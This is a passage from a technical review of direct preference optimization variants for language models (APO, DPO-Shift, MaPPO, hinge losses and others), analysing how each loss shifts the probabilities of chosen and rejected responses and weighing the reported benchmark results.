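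With the smaller β, APO-zero lowered the log-probability of the model's initial output 18 times as much but raised that of expert speech slightly less. For a 200-token sequence, a fall of 9.243 nats per token gives a reward of about −18 at β = 0.01. The direct push on a sequence is essentially zero at that reward, so much of the fall probably came from updates on other sequences.

### APO in training libraries

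Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used library for preference training, includes both losses as options of its DPO trainer, named "apo_zero" and "apo_down". Its documentation, *DPO Trainer*, recommends "apo_zero" when the model is worse than the chosen responses and "apo_down" when it is better. The trainer does not compare the model with the data, so the user has to judge which case applies.

TRL records the average chosen and rejected rewards separately, along with their margin, so a user can check whether the chosen reward is moving in the intended direction on average, though individual pairs may move the other way. The trainer can also combine several weighted losses, such as DPO plus a likelihood term for the chosen response.

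The source code of EasyDeL (2025), another training library, writes the losses with added constants:

L_zero = [1 − σ(r̂_w)] + σ(r̂_l)

L_down = σ(r̂_w) + [1 − σ(r̂_w − r̂_l)]

The constants do not affect the gradients, but they make this code's loss values 1 higher than those from the published formulas, so the loss starts at 1 instead of 0 and stays positive. The same file contains a function for a paired KTO loss that computes the ordinary DPO loss, without an anchor, so an option's name does not always show whether the option fixes the level.

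The model card for Hugging Face's own *SmolLM3 3B* lists APO as the alignment step after supervised fine-tuning. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that APO-zero added 15 to 20 percentage points over the supervised model on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. That gain includes everything that preference training contributed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor.

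### A stronger upward push

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, used a variant called APO-up to teach a model new words. They kept the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model frozen and trained only the embedding of one new word, for example a word meaning that the answer should have a certain length. In early experiments with DPO, both responses lost probability and the generated text degenerated. They then added a second term:

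L_up = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l) − log σ(r̂_w)

The first term of the printed formula adds the reference model's log-probabilities, whereas DPO subtracts them. This appears to be a misprint, since the accompanying text describes the term as the DPO loss.

In APO-up, the weight on the chosen response is σ(−margin) + σ(−r̂_w), and the weight on the rejected one is σ(−margin). These weights start at 1 and 0.5, so APO-up favors the chosen response from the first step, while APO-zero starts with equal weights. The upward push doesn't fade when the chosen reward falls. With a chosen reward of −2 and a rejected reward of −4, the weights are 1.00 and 0.12. The push fades only when the chosen reward is well above zero.

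Hewitt and colleagues say that the added term made training much more stable. They used β = 0.2 and stopped training when the loss had fallen by 0.2. If the rejected response's log-probability doesn't change, a rise of about one nat in the chosen response's log-probability is enough to lower the loss by that much, so these runs provide little evidence about how APO-up behaves in longer training.

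A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), compared the combined loss with plain likelihood training. The new words' overall score for producing the intended behavior was 92% with the combined loss and 70% with likelihood alone. But likelihood training ignores the rejected responses, so the comparison doesn't show how much the upward term added to DPO.

### Stopping at a threshold

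Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, replaced the σ terms in APO-zero with hinges. They wanted training to stop spending effort on responses that the model already handles well. With their margin of 1, and with β applied once, the loss is

L_hinge = max(0, 1 − r̂_w) + max(0, 1 + r̂_l)

The loss pushes the chosen response's reward up with a constant strength of 1 until it reaches +1, then stops. It pushes the rejected response's reward down in the same way until it reaches −1. The loss therefore reaches its minimum wherever the chosen reward is at least +1 and the rejected reward is at most −1. Unlike in APO-zero, the push does not weaken when a response has moved far in the wrong direction, so it is as strong at a chosen reward of −5 as at the start.

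The published formula multiplies by β twice, because the paper's definition of the reward already includes β. A later passage defines the reward without β, which suggests that the extra factor is a slip in notation. At β = 0.1, the threshold would be 10 nats with one factor of β and 100 nats with two.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three epochs. The table gives its AlpacaEval win rates, in percent, against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

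| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.92 | 16.39 |
| DPO | 34.41 | 15.02 |
| DPO with a hinge | 34.60 | 16.37 |
| APO-zero | 34.02 | 15.68 |
| APO-zero with hinges | 36.02 | 17.07 |
| APO-zero with smoothed hinges | 34.10 | 12.67 |

The hinge version scored highest on both measures, but it beat APO-zero by only 2.0 and 1.4 points, and each model's score has a standard deviation of about 1.7. Yao and colleagues did little tuning and don't report whether the probability of the chosen responses rose.

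Their explanation for the gain is also doubtful. They suggest that easy pairs, where the better answer is simply longer, reach the threshold early and drop out, so the model learns from harder ones. But they also report that log-ratios rarely passed the threshold even late in training, which a threshold of 100 nats would explain. Few pairs would then have dropped out, and the loss would mostly have applied a constant push.

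The smoothed version replaces max(0, x) with log(1 + e^x). This turns the loss into

−log σ(r̂_w − 1) − log σ(−1 − r̂_l)

which is the plain cross-entropy that BCO starts from, with separate zero points at +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. Its push never stops completely, so the finite minimum disappears again. Yao and colleagues think they set β too high for this version, which may account for its low length-controlled score.

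All these variants apply one rule to the whole dataset. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose choosing between APO-zero and APO-down for each pair, using a reward model to score the responses before training, but leave this to future work.

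## Which margin changes shift the level of both responses?

Many variants of DPO change the margin inside the loss instead of adding a separate term for each response. Subtracting a constant from the margin, or giving it a target, changes the gap that the loss favors between the two rewards but doesn't constrain their common level. Multiplying the rejected response's reward by a factor other than 1 makes the loss depend on the level too.

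### Offsets and targets

DPO with an offset (ODPO) requires the chosen response to lead by an extra amount Δ:

L_offset = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l − Δ)

IPO penalizes the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a target of 1/(2β). Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the IPO loss or the loss for DPO with an offset, just as it does not change the standard DPO loss. The three models with the same DPO loss at β = 0.1 all have a reward margin of 2. With an offset of 1, each has a loss of 0.313. Under IPO, each has a log-ratio gap of 20 nats against a target of 5, so each has a loss of 225.

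SimPO also subtracts a constant, γ, from its comparison of per-token averages, where |y| is a response's length in tokens:

L_SimPO = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ)

A derivation in *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows that γ affects only the strength of the update, which both responses share, and that a larger γ keeps it high for longer. The offset in ODPO works the same way. At a margin of 2, an offset of 1 raises the weight on both responses from 0.119 to 0.269. If lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's, the offset makes both fall faster.

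SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, which changes the relative weight of the two responses. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 400, the chosen log-probability gets twice the weight of the rejected one. If the lengths are swapped, it gets half. SimPO can therefore favor raising both total log-probabilities when the chosen response is shorter, and lowering both when it is longer. Adding the same amount to both per-token averages still leaves the loss unchanged.

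In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on the TL;DR summaries with several of these losses. SimPO and a length-averaged version of IPO lowered the average log-probability per token of both chosen and rejected responses. R-DPO, whose offset depends on the difference in length between the two responses, also lowered the probability of both. In Li's comparison on GSM8K, ODPO scored 1.4 points below DPO, a difference well within the noise.

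### Multiplying the rejected reward

Now let a factor f multiply the rejected response's reward:

L_f = −log σ(r̂_w − f · r̂_l)

Adding c to both rewards changes the quantity inside the brackets by c − fc = (1 − f)c. Raising both rewards therefore lowers the loss when f is below 1, while lowering both reduces it when f is above 1. The table gives the loss for the same three models.

| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | f = 0.75 | f = 0.95 | f = 1 (DPO) | f = 1.25 |
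|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1 | 0.160 | 0.133 | 0.127 | 0.100 |
| +3, +1 | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.127 | 0.160 |
| −2, −4 | 0.313 | 0.153 | 0.127 | 0.049 |

At f = 0.75, the model that has made even the rejected response more probable has the lowest loss. The factor favors raising both responses, but the loss doesn't specify how far they should rise. At f = 0, the loss no longer depends on the rejected response and only raises the chosen one.

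When f is close to 1, the preference for a higher level is weak. At f = 0.95, if both responses fall by 20 nats, the rejected one has to fall only about 1 nat more for the loss to return to its old value. At f = 0.5, it has to fall another 20 nats.

### DPO-Shift and its one-step theorem

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed this loss with f between 0 and 1 as a remedy for likelihood displacement. *3D-Properties* (2024) had already suggested separate coefficients for the two responses, β⁺ and β⁻, with the smaller one on the rejected response. This is the same loss with f = β⁻/β⁺.

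In DPO-Shift, f can stay fixed or change linearly during training. An increasing schedule starts at a minimum such as 0.75 and reaches 1 at the last step, so training ends as ordinary DPO. A decreasing schedule starts at 1 and ends at the minimum.

Their theorem compares one update of DPO-Shift with one update of DPO from the same parameters. As before, g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and g_w · g_l is their overlap. To first order, the differences are

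chosen log-probability: (1 − f) · u₁, where u₁ averages a positive weight times g_w · g_l

reward accuracy: (1 − f) · u₂, where u₂ averages a positive weight times (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, and the theorem uses a smoothed version of it. The first result follows from the spillover between responses, because DPO-Shift removes a fraction 1 − f of the downward push on the rejected response and so removes the same fraction of the spillover onto the chosen one. The second result is the drawback, since a weaker push on the rejected response usually makes the margin grow less.

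Suppose that the rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one and the overlap is 1.5 times ‖g_w‖². At the first step, the changes in log-probability are proportional to these numbers:

| f | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.50 | −2.50 | +2.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.43 | −2.30 | +1.88 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.75 |
| 0.3 | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.25 |

In every row below the first, the chosen response has a higher probability than under DPO, as the theorem predicts. At f = 0.95 its probability still falls below the reference model's, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees only an improvement over DPO.

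Yang and colleagues measured the signs on UltraFeedback test pairs, using Llama 3-8B after supervised fine-tuning. The chosen-probability term was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the margin term was negative for 81.7%. The appendix describes the 81.7% as positive, but this looks like a slip because the average in the main text is clearly negative. So for most pairs, an f below 1 helps the chosen response and slows the growth of the margin.

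DPO lowers the chosen response only when the overlap exceeds ‖g_w‖², so a positive overlap is not enough. The reported averages imply that the overlap is at most about a fifth of ‖g_l‖², but Yang and colleagues do not give ‖g_w‖², so these figures don't show how many chosen responses DPO would lower at the first step.

The theorem also becomes less exact as training goes on. Its proof uses the same overall weight for both methods, which is correct only while the rejected reward is zero. When the chosen reward is −2 and the rejected reward is −4, DPO weights both responses by 0.119. DPO-Shift with f = 0.75 has a smaller margin (1 instead of 2), so it weights the chosen response by 0.269 and the rejected one by 0.202. It therefore pushes the rejected response down harder than DPO does. The proof also omits the effect of other pairs in the batch on a given response.

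### What happened at different values of f

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback and, separately, on the smaller Capybara dataset. As f decreased from 0.95 to 0.5, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected test responses rose, which is the common shift the loss favors, and reward accuracy fell. Even f = 0.99 visibly raised the log-probabilities of chosen responses relative to DPO, with almost no change in reward accuracy. A 1% change in one weight may have such a large effect because the factor acts at every step and changes the difference between upward and downward effects that can nearly cancel.

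Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a lower value means that a model finds the text more probable. On the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback test set, perplexity was 4.475 for DPO-Shift at f = 0.95 and 18.996 for DPO, a difference of about 1.45 nats per token, or nearly 290 nats over a 200-token response. Perplexity measures the level of the chosen responses directly, so this result confirms that the method shifts the level but adds no separate evidence about the quality of the model's own answers. Yang and colleagues don't give the perplexity before preference training, which would show whether the chosen responses became more probable or only lost less probability than under DPO.

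For quality, they used MT-Bench with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows scores out of ten for some of the settings.

| Setting | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| Fixed, 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| Fixed, 0.6 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
| Fixed, 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| Fixed, 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| Fixed, 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
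| Increasing from 0.75 | 6.59 | 6.78 |
| Increasing from 0.95 | 6.52 | 7.04 |
| Decreasing to 0.75 | 6.61 | 6.74 |
| Decreasing to 0.95 | 6.61 | 6.94 |

Across all 16 settings and both models, DPO-Shift beat DPO in 10 cases, tied in one and lost in 21. Low fixed values of f clearly lowered scores. Near 1, the differences were mostly noise. Llama's score dropped by about 0.3 between f = 0.9 and f = 0.95, which is more than the best setting's lead over DPO. No fixed value beat DPO on Qwen. Even if the method made no difference, we would expect the best of 16 settings to score slightly above the baseline.

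Yang and colleagues argue that MT-Bench does not fully capture how well a model aligns with the chosen responses, so they also compared DPO-Shift and DPO directly. Llama 3.3 70B judged both models' answers to questions from UltraFeedback and Capybara, and preferred DPO-Shift when f was close to 1. However, the judge was also given a reference answer from the dataset and asked which response was closer to it in meaning. This favors models whose answers resemble the data, and raising the probability of the chosen responses should increase that resemblance. The prompt also listed helpfulness and accuracy, but the results don't separate the criteria.

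When trained on UltraFeedback with f = 1.05, Llama 3-8B quickly collapsed and produced unreadable text. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the mostly positive overlap, which makes a larger f lower the probability of the chosen responses further. The model can also reduce this loss by lowering the probability of both responses without learning to tell them apart. With f below 1, it can do so by raising both, but a probability can't rise above one, whereas it can fall indefinitely. APO-down also lowers the probability of both responses, but it uses a different loss, so this one run doesn't show that every such method is unstable.

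### A different factor for each pair

The overlap is positive for some pairs and negative for others, so no single f suits them all. Yang and colleagues propose measuring the overlap for every pair before training, then using an f below 1 where it is positive and above 1 where it is negative. Where it is negative, the theorem predicts that both the chosen probability and the margin will rise. They do not test this proposal. The overlap changes as the model learns and could switch sign, which would make the f chosen at the start wrong for that pair.

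Gradient overlap can also change sign within a response. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the chosen and rejected answers were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", DPO raised the probability of the chosen answer. When both answers continued with identical words, DPO lowered that probability, and more so with a longer ending. The gradients of the contrasting words pointed in opposite directions, while those of the identical words were closely aligned. A single factor applied to the whole response treats both kinds of token alike. Yuan and colleagues suggest a loss that learns to compare only the significant tokens, but they do not test it.

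*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the DPO-Shift loss but sets the factor f to the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, two correct solutions to a printing problem score 0.95 and 0.91, so f is 0.04 and the loss hardly pushes the rejected solution down. When the difference is as large as possible, f is 1 and the loss is the same as DPO's. Setting f this way protects good responses that narrowly lose a comparison, however much the two responses' gradients overlap.

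Lan and colleagues derive the factor from a prior probability, but they chose that prior to produce this loss. The prior also exceeds one whenever the rejected response's implicit reward is positive and f is below 1. The experiments are better support than the derivation. For the printing problem, the chosen solution's log-probability went from −14.3 to −121.5 under DPO and to −10.4 under MaPPO. The rejected solution's log-probability still fell from −43.4 to −321.1 under MaPPO. With f = 0.04, most of that fall probably came from training on other pairs.

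Lan and colleagues sampled eight responses per UltraFeedback prompt from the model itself and paired the best with the worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, MaPPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.7 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.2 | 30.6 | 14.2 | 18.4 |
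| Llama-3-8B | 22.5 | 28.4 | 22.4 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0 | 38.2 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 | 87.1 |

These gains are much larger and more consistent than those of DPO-Shift, and most are several times the standard error of 1.0 to 1.7 points on AlpacaEval. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the factor also improved SimPO by 7.6 points on AlpacaEval and 5.3 on Arena-Hard, and IPO by 1.1 and 11.4. But MaPPO uses the size of the reward difference, while DPO uses only its sign. A comparison with a constant f of the same average size would show how much of the gain comes from shifting the level and how much from this extra information.

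### Reweighting the gradients directly

Each of these losses makes two pushes, one on each response, and f changes the ratio between them. Yuan and colleagues derived the general condition. If the loss pushes the chosen response up with weight d_w and the rejected one down with weight d_l, then for a small step:

- the chosen response rises if g_w · g_l < (d_w/d_l) · ‖g_w‖²
- the rejected response falls if g_w · g_l < (d_l/d_w) · ‖g_l‖²

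A larger ratio d_w/d_l makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. The ratio is 1 for DPO and 1/f for DPO-Shift. In the numerical example above, both conditions hold only when f is between 0.375 and 0.667. Above that range both responses fall, and below it both rise.

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* calls the range of suitable ratios the disentanglement band. Its width depends on the cosine similarity of the two gradients, and it shrinks to a single point as they become parallel. The safest ratio is ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, the center of the band on a logarithmic scale. Yuan and colleagues had already suggested this ratio, which results from dividing each gradient by its own length. They often found that the rejected gradient was longer. When it is, the center corresponds to an f below 1.

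Reward calibration, the correction introduced with the band, steers training toward this center. It multiplies the chosen gradient by a factor and divides the rejected gradient by the same factor, without changing the loss value. The loss still does not depend on the level, but the updates no longer follow the loss's true gradient, so the level can move differently. To save time, the method estimates gradient lengths from the output layer or the last trainable adapter layers and smooths them over steps. With calibration, a Mistral-7B run took about 11.4 hours instead of 11.

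A loss with separate terms for the two responses can still have an unsuitable ratio. DDRO, one such loss, averaged only 16.5% on six benchmarks with Mistral-7B, including 0% on GSM8K. Reward calibration raised the average to 36.3%. CPO's extra likelihood term can instead push the ratio above the band, so that both responses gain probability.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, set the weights from the log-probabilities. Their Balanced-DPO multiplies the chosen reward by λ_w and the rejected one by 1 − λ_w, where

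λ_w = log π_θ(y_l|x) / (log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x))

If the chosen response has a log-probability of −200 and the rejected one −300, λ_w is 0.6. If we treat λ_w as a constant, the balance between the two pushes is the same as with f = 0.67. Swapping the two log-probabilities gives an equivalent f of 1.5, which favors lowering both. Long chosen responses tend to have low log-probabilities, so they are the most likely to fall in this second case. As the rejected response's log-probability falls, λ_w grows and the balance moves back toward the chosen response.

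Yang and colleagues' motive also differs from that of Ma and colleagues, who measure gradients with respect to probabilities instead of log-probabilities. On that scale, DPO acts more strongly on the less probable response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that the curvature of the logarithm lets the rejected response dominate training even when both probabilities move as intended. Ma and colleagues' analysis assumes that the gradients of different responses' raw scores are almost orthogonal, which leaves out most of the spillover that DPO-Shift is meant to reduce.

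In Ma and colleagues' tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, Balanced-DPO raised the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and lowered the harm score from −1.94 to −4.13. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the helpfulness score barely changed (1.38 to 1.45) and the harm score fell from −2.98 to −3.81. A version that changed only the gradients and could also reduce the chosen response's weight did best on a synthetic task but was unstable on real data, where it scored slightly below DPO. Ma and colleagues say their budget ruled out larger models and datasets.

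Changing the rejected responses can alter the overlap without any reweighting. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write code, keeping the DPO loss and the chosen responses fixed. As they raised the share of rejected responses from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 0% to 100%, with the rest coming from a model the same size as the one being trained, the success rate increased from 59.7% to 63.3%. They also tested explanations based on how optimization acts on each pair, but these did not consistently account for why the smaller models' responses worked better.

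## When should the chosen response rise, and when should it fall?

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose raising the probability of the chosen response if it is better than what the model already writes, and lowering it if it is worse. In their example, a model whose answers usually deserve 9 out of 10 trains on pairs in which the chosen answer deserves 8 and the rejected one 6. The label is correct, but raising the probability of the chosen answer makes the model more likely to write something worse than usual. The model can still learn from whatever makes an 8 better than a 6, and APO-down is meant to teach it this without making either answer more probable.

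This situation is common in public data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ranked the models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A weaker model can still write the better answer to a particular prompt, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the winning responses are worse than Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own. Because UltraFeedback's responses are fixed, the share is higher for stronger models.

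### Four datasets from the same prompts

To test the rule, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged the on-policy pairs and wrote the chosen responses in the last two datasets. The researchers discarded badly formatted outputs and revisions that changed the length too much.

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Chosen response compared with the model |
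|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | UltraFeedback's preferred response | Another UltraFeedback response | Usually weaker |
| On-policy judge | Better of two samples from the model | Worse of the two | Slightly better |
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of the model's answer | The model's answer | Stronger |
| Stronger Preferred | A new answer by GPT-4 Turbo | The model's answer | Stronger |

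CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions) used GPT-4 Turbo to revise the answer, with instructions to improve it as little as possible and copy everything that needed no correction.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on each dataset with five objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses, KTO on pairs and APO-zero all raise the chosen response's reward. APO-down mostly lowers it, and DPO's rewards mostly followed APO-down's in these runs.

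They tested each model after each of the 18 epochs. The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, taken from existing benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version, which has different questions. The table gives the change in percentage points for the best of the 18 checkpoints and for their average.

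| Dataset | Objective | June, best | June, average | August, best | August, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy judge | DPO | +1.10 | −0.74 | +4.30 | +2.85 |
| | KTO on pairs | −1.00 | −2.89 | +4.05 | +1.18 |
| | SFT | −1.95 | −1.63 | +2.85 | +0.42 |
| | APO-zero | +0.80 | −1.99 | +4.65 | +1.26 |
| | APO-down | +2.70 | +0.64 | +4.80 | +3.52 |
| On-policy judge | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
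| | KTO on pairs | +2.45 | −0.51 | +5.05 | +1.13 |
| | SFT | +0.65 | −0.91 | +4.20 | +2.55 |
| | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 |
| | APO-down | +3.65 | +1.60 | +4.25 | +3.06 |
| CLAIR | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| | KTO on pairs | +2.15 | +0.79 | +4.65 | +2.92 |
| | SFT | +0.65 | −0.91 | +2.70 | +0.92 |
| | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| | APO-down | −1.05 | −5.22 | −1.20 | −3.61 |
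| Stronger Preferred | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
| | KTO on pairs | −1.20 | −5.21 | +2.25 | +0.50 |
| | SFT | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 |
| | APO-zero | −1.70 | −2.72 | −4.85 | −12.02 |
| | APO-down | −6.50 | −12.51 | +1.65 | +0.16 |

Some of the June results for SFT must be misprints. On the off-policy data, the best checkpoint scores below the average, which is impossible, and the figures for the on-policy and CLAIR datasets are identical.

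### Where the rule works

On the off-policy data, whose chosen responses are mostly weaker than the model's own, APO-down scores highest in every column. The other objectives also fit the rule, since SFT, KTO and APO-zero, which all push the chosen response up, average lower than DPO and APO-down on both versions of the test. APO-down's average lead over DPO is only 1.4 and 0.7 points.

The order is reversed on CLAIR. APO-zero leads in every column, and its best checkpoint closes 45% of the gap between the original model and GPT-4 Turbo. Even the best APO-down checkpoint scores below the original model. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 show the same reversal. APO-zero lost 2.4 points on the off-policy data and gained 5.1 on CLAIR, while APO-down gained 2.4 on the off-policy data and lost 6.3 on CLAIR.

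The 7.65-point gain overstates what a user could expect, because it comes from the best of 18 scores on the same test used to select the checkpoint. The June version has 988 questions, so a single score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. More than half of the gain comes from trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

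D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained each combination of dataset and objective only once, but another of their experiments gives some idea of how much the results depend on training details. APO-zero has a separate term for each response, so splitting every pair into two single examples leaves the total loss unchanged except for a constant, and only the grouping of examples into updates differs. Yet when they did this on CLAIR, APO-zero's average change fell from +2.93 to −1.49 in June and from +4.39 to +1.13 in August. Both figures are still well above APO-down's, so the main contrast on CLAIR holds. Differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table could easily come from training details.

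### The same strong model, with worse results

APO-zero's performance depends on more than the strength of the chosen response. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, but APO-zero did well only on CLAIR. On Stronger Preferred, SFT beat every contrastive loss (a loss that compares chosen and rejected responses), and most of those losses made the model worse.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to how the pairs differ. A CLAIR revision and the original answer share about 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 24% for Stronger Preferred pairs. Most of the differences in a light revision are improvements, whereas two independently written answers differ in tone, layout and length as well as quality, and a contrastive loss can use any of these differences to separate them.

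The rejected responses may also contribute. In both datasets they are the model's own answers, so a contrastive loss lowers the probability of text the model normally writes, including the good parts. When the chosen response is a revision of the rejected one, it keeps many of those good parts, which offsets some of the decrease. A completely new answer offsets less of it. SFT does not directly lower the probability of the model's own answers, which could explain why it did best here.

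The APO results on Stronger Preferred also probably contain an error, a swap of the two August rows. APO-zero's average change drops from −2.72 in June to −12.02 in August, while APO-down's rises from −12.51 to +0.16. No other average in the table changes by more than six points between the two versions. When APO-zero was trained on the split pairs, its August average was +0.50, close to the +0.16 listed for APO-down. If the rows are swapped, APO-zero beats APO-down on both versions, as the rule predicts for strong data, but SFT still beats both methods.

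### Should the better of two samples become more probable?

The on-policy dataset is a harder case, in which the chosen response is only slightly better than the model's average answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues name APO-zero as the best objective, and its best checkpoint leads on both versions. But APO-down has the higher average on both, and it gained more on AlpacaEval 2 (7.6 points against 5.5). DPO also has a higher average than all three objectives that push the chosen response up, as it did on the weak data.

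The best checkpoint is a less reliable measure than the average here because APO-zero's scores varied more between checkpoints, and a more variable series tends to have a higher peak. Its standard deviations were 1.66 and 1.28 points, against 0.95 and 0.76 for APO-down. The averages are also inconclusive. With split pairs, APO-zero averaged +1.31 in June, slightly below APO-down, and +3.92 in August, above it.

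The theory behind QRPO suggests why APO-zero has no clear advantage. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compare the chosen response with what the model usually writes, but under the RLHF objective a response should become more likely only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is higher than the model's average reward. The better of two samples often has a reward between that average and β log Z, so its probability should fall even though it is better than the model's average output.

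Suppose a perfectly consistent judge picks the better of two independent samples from the reference model. Each sample's quantile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, QRPO's threshold is 0.77, and the chosen response is below it only if both samples are. The chance of that is 0.77², so about 59% of chosen responses should lose probability.

The best of N samples has an average quantile of N/(N + 1), and its quantile falls below a threshold t with probability t^N. The last three columns give the share of chosen responses that should lose probability.

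| Samples per prompt | Average quantile of the best | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 59% | 91% | 99% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 21% | 75% | 96% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.5% | 39% | 87% |

At β = 0.1, taking the best of three samples is enough for more than half of the chosen responses to rise, but at β = 0.01 it takes the best of 15. A judge who sometimes picks the worse response lowers the average quantile of the chosen responses, so more of them should fall.

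For APO and DPO, these percentages are only suggestive, because the threshold depends on the reward, which for QRPO is the quantile itself. If the reward were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold at β = 0.1 would be five standard deviations above the mean, and practically no sampled response would reach it. If rewards varied very little compared with β, the threshold would be close to the mean, and about three quarters of the chosen responses in pairs should rise. APO also has no target level, so it can move a response too far even in the right direction.

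### Learning from two weak responses

The weak-data half of the rule assumes that a model can learn from a pair of responses that are both worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with DPO in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They proposed that the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta, can improve a model even when imitating the better response would make the model worse.

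They first removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, either with DPO on the pairs or with SFT on the chosen responses. In another experiment, the chosen responses came from the model being trained and the rejected ones from a smaller Llama model. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

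| Model and pairs | Before training | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, its own responses over those of Llama 3B | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO's gains are small, between 0.4 and 1.2 points, but imitating the same chosen responses lowered the average every time. When the pairs in the last row were reversed, DPO lowered the score to 63.2.

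A simpler experiment shows that DPO can push a model far beyond its training data. Llama 3B initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Geng and colleagues trained it on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. SFT on the chosen responses reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The DPO model had presumably become less likely to write responses with three headings, even though it was trained to prefer them. It also went far past any useful number of headings, which is a risk when a loss rewards movement in one direction without specifying where to stop.

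The largest test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had finished supervised fine-tuning and averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its average to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 57.5, so its responses were about as good as the Tülu model's before this training. A stricter test took the chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 45.8, and the rejected responses from an even smaller model. This raised the Tülu model's average to 59.3.

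These experiments support D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' warning about weak data, since raising the likelihood of weak responses through imitation does harm, while learning from the difference between paired responses helps. The experiments compare DPO with SFT, not APO-down with APO-zero, so they don't show that an explicit downward push is better than leaving the direction open. SimPO, which like DPO doesn't fix a level, scored 62.4 with the same pairs, compared with 63.4 for DPO.

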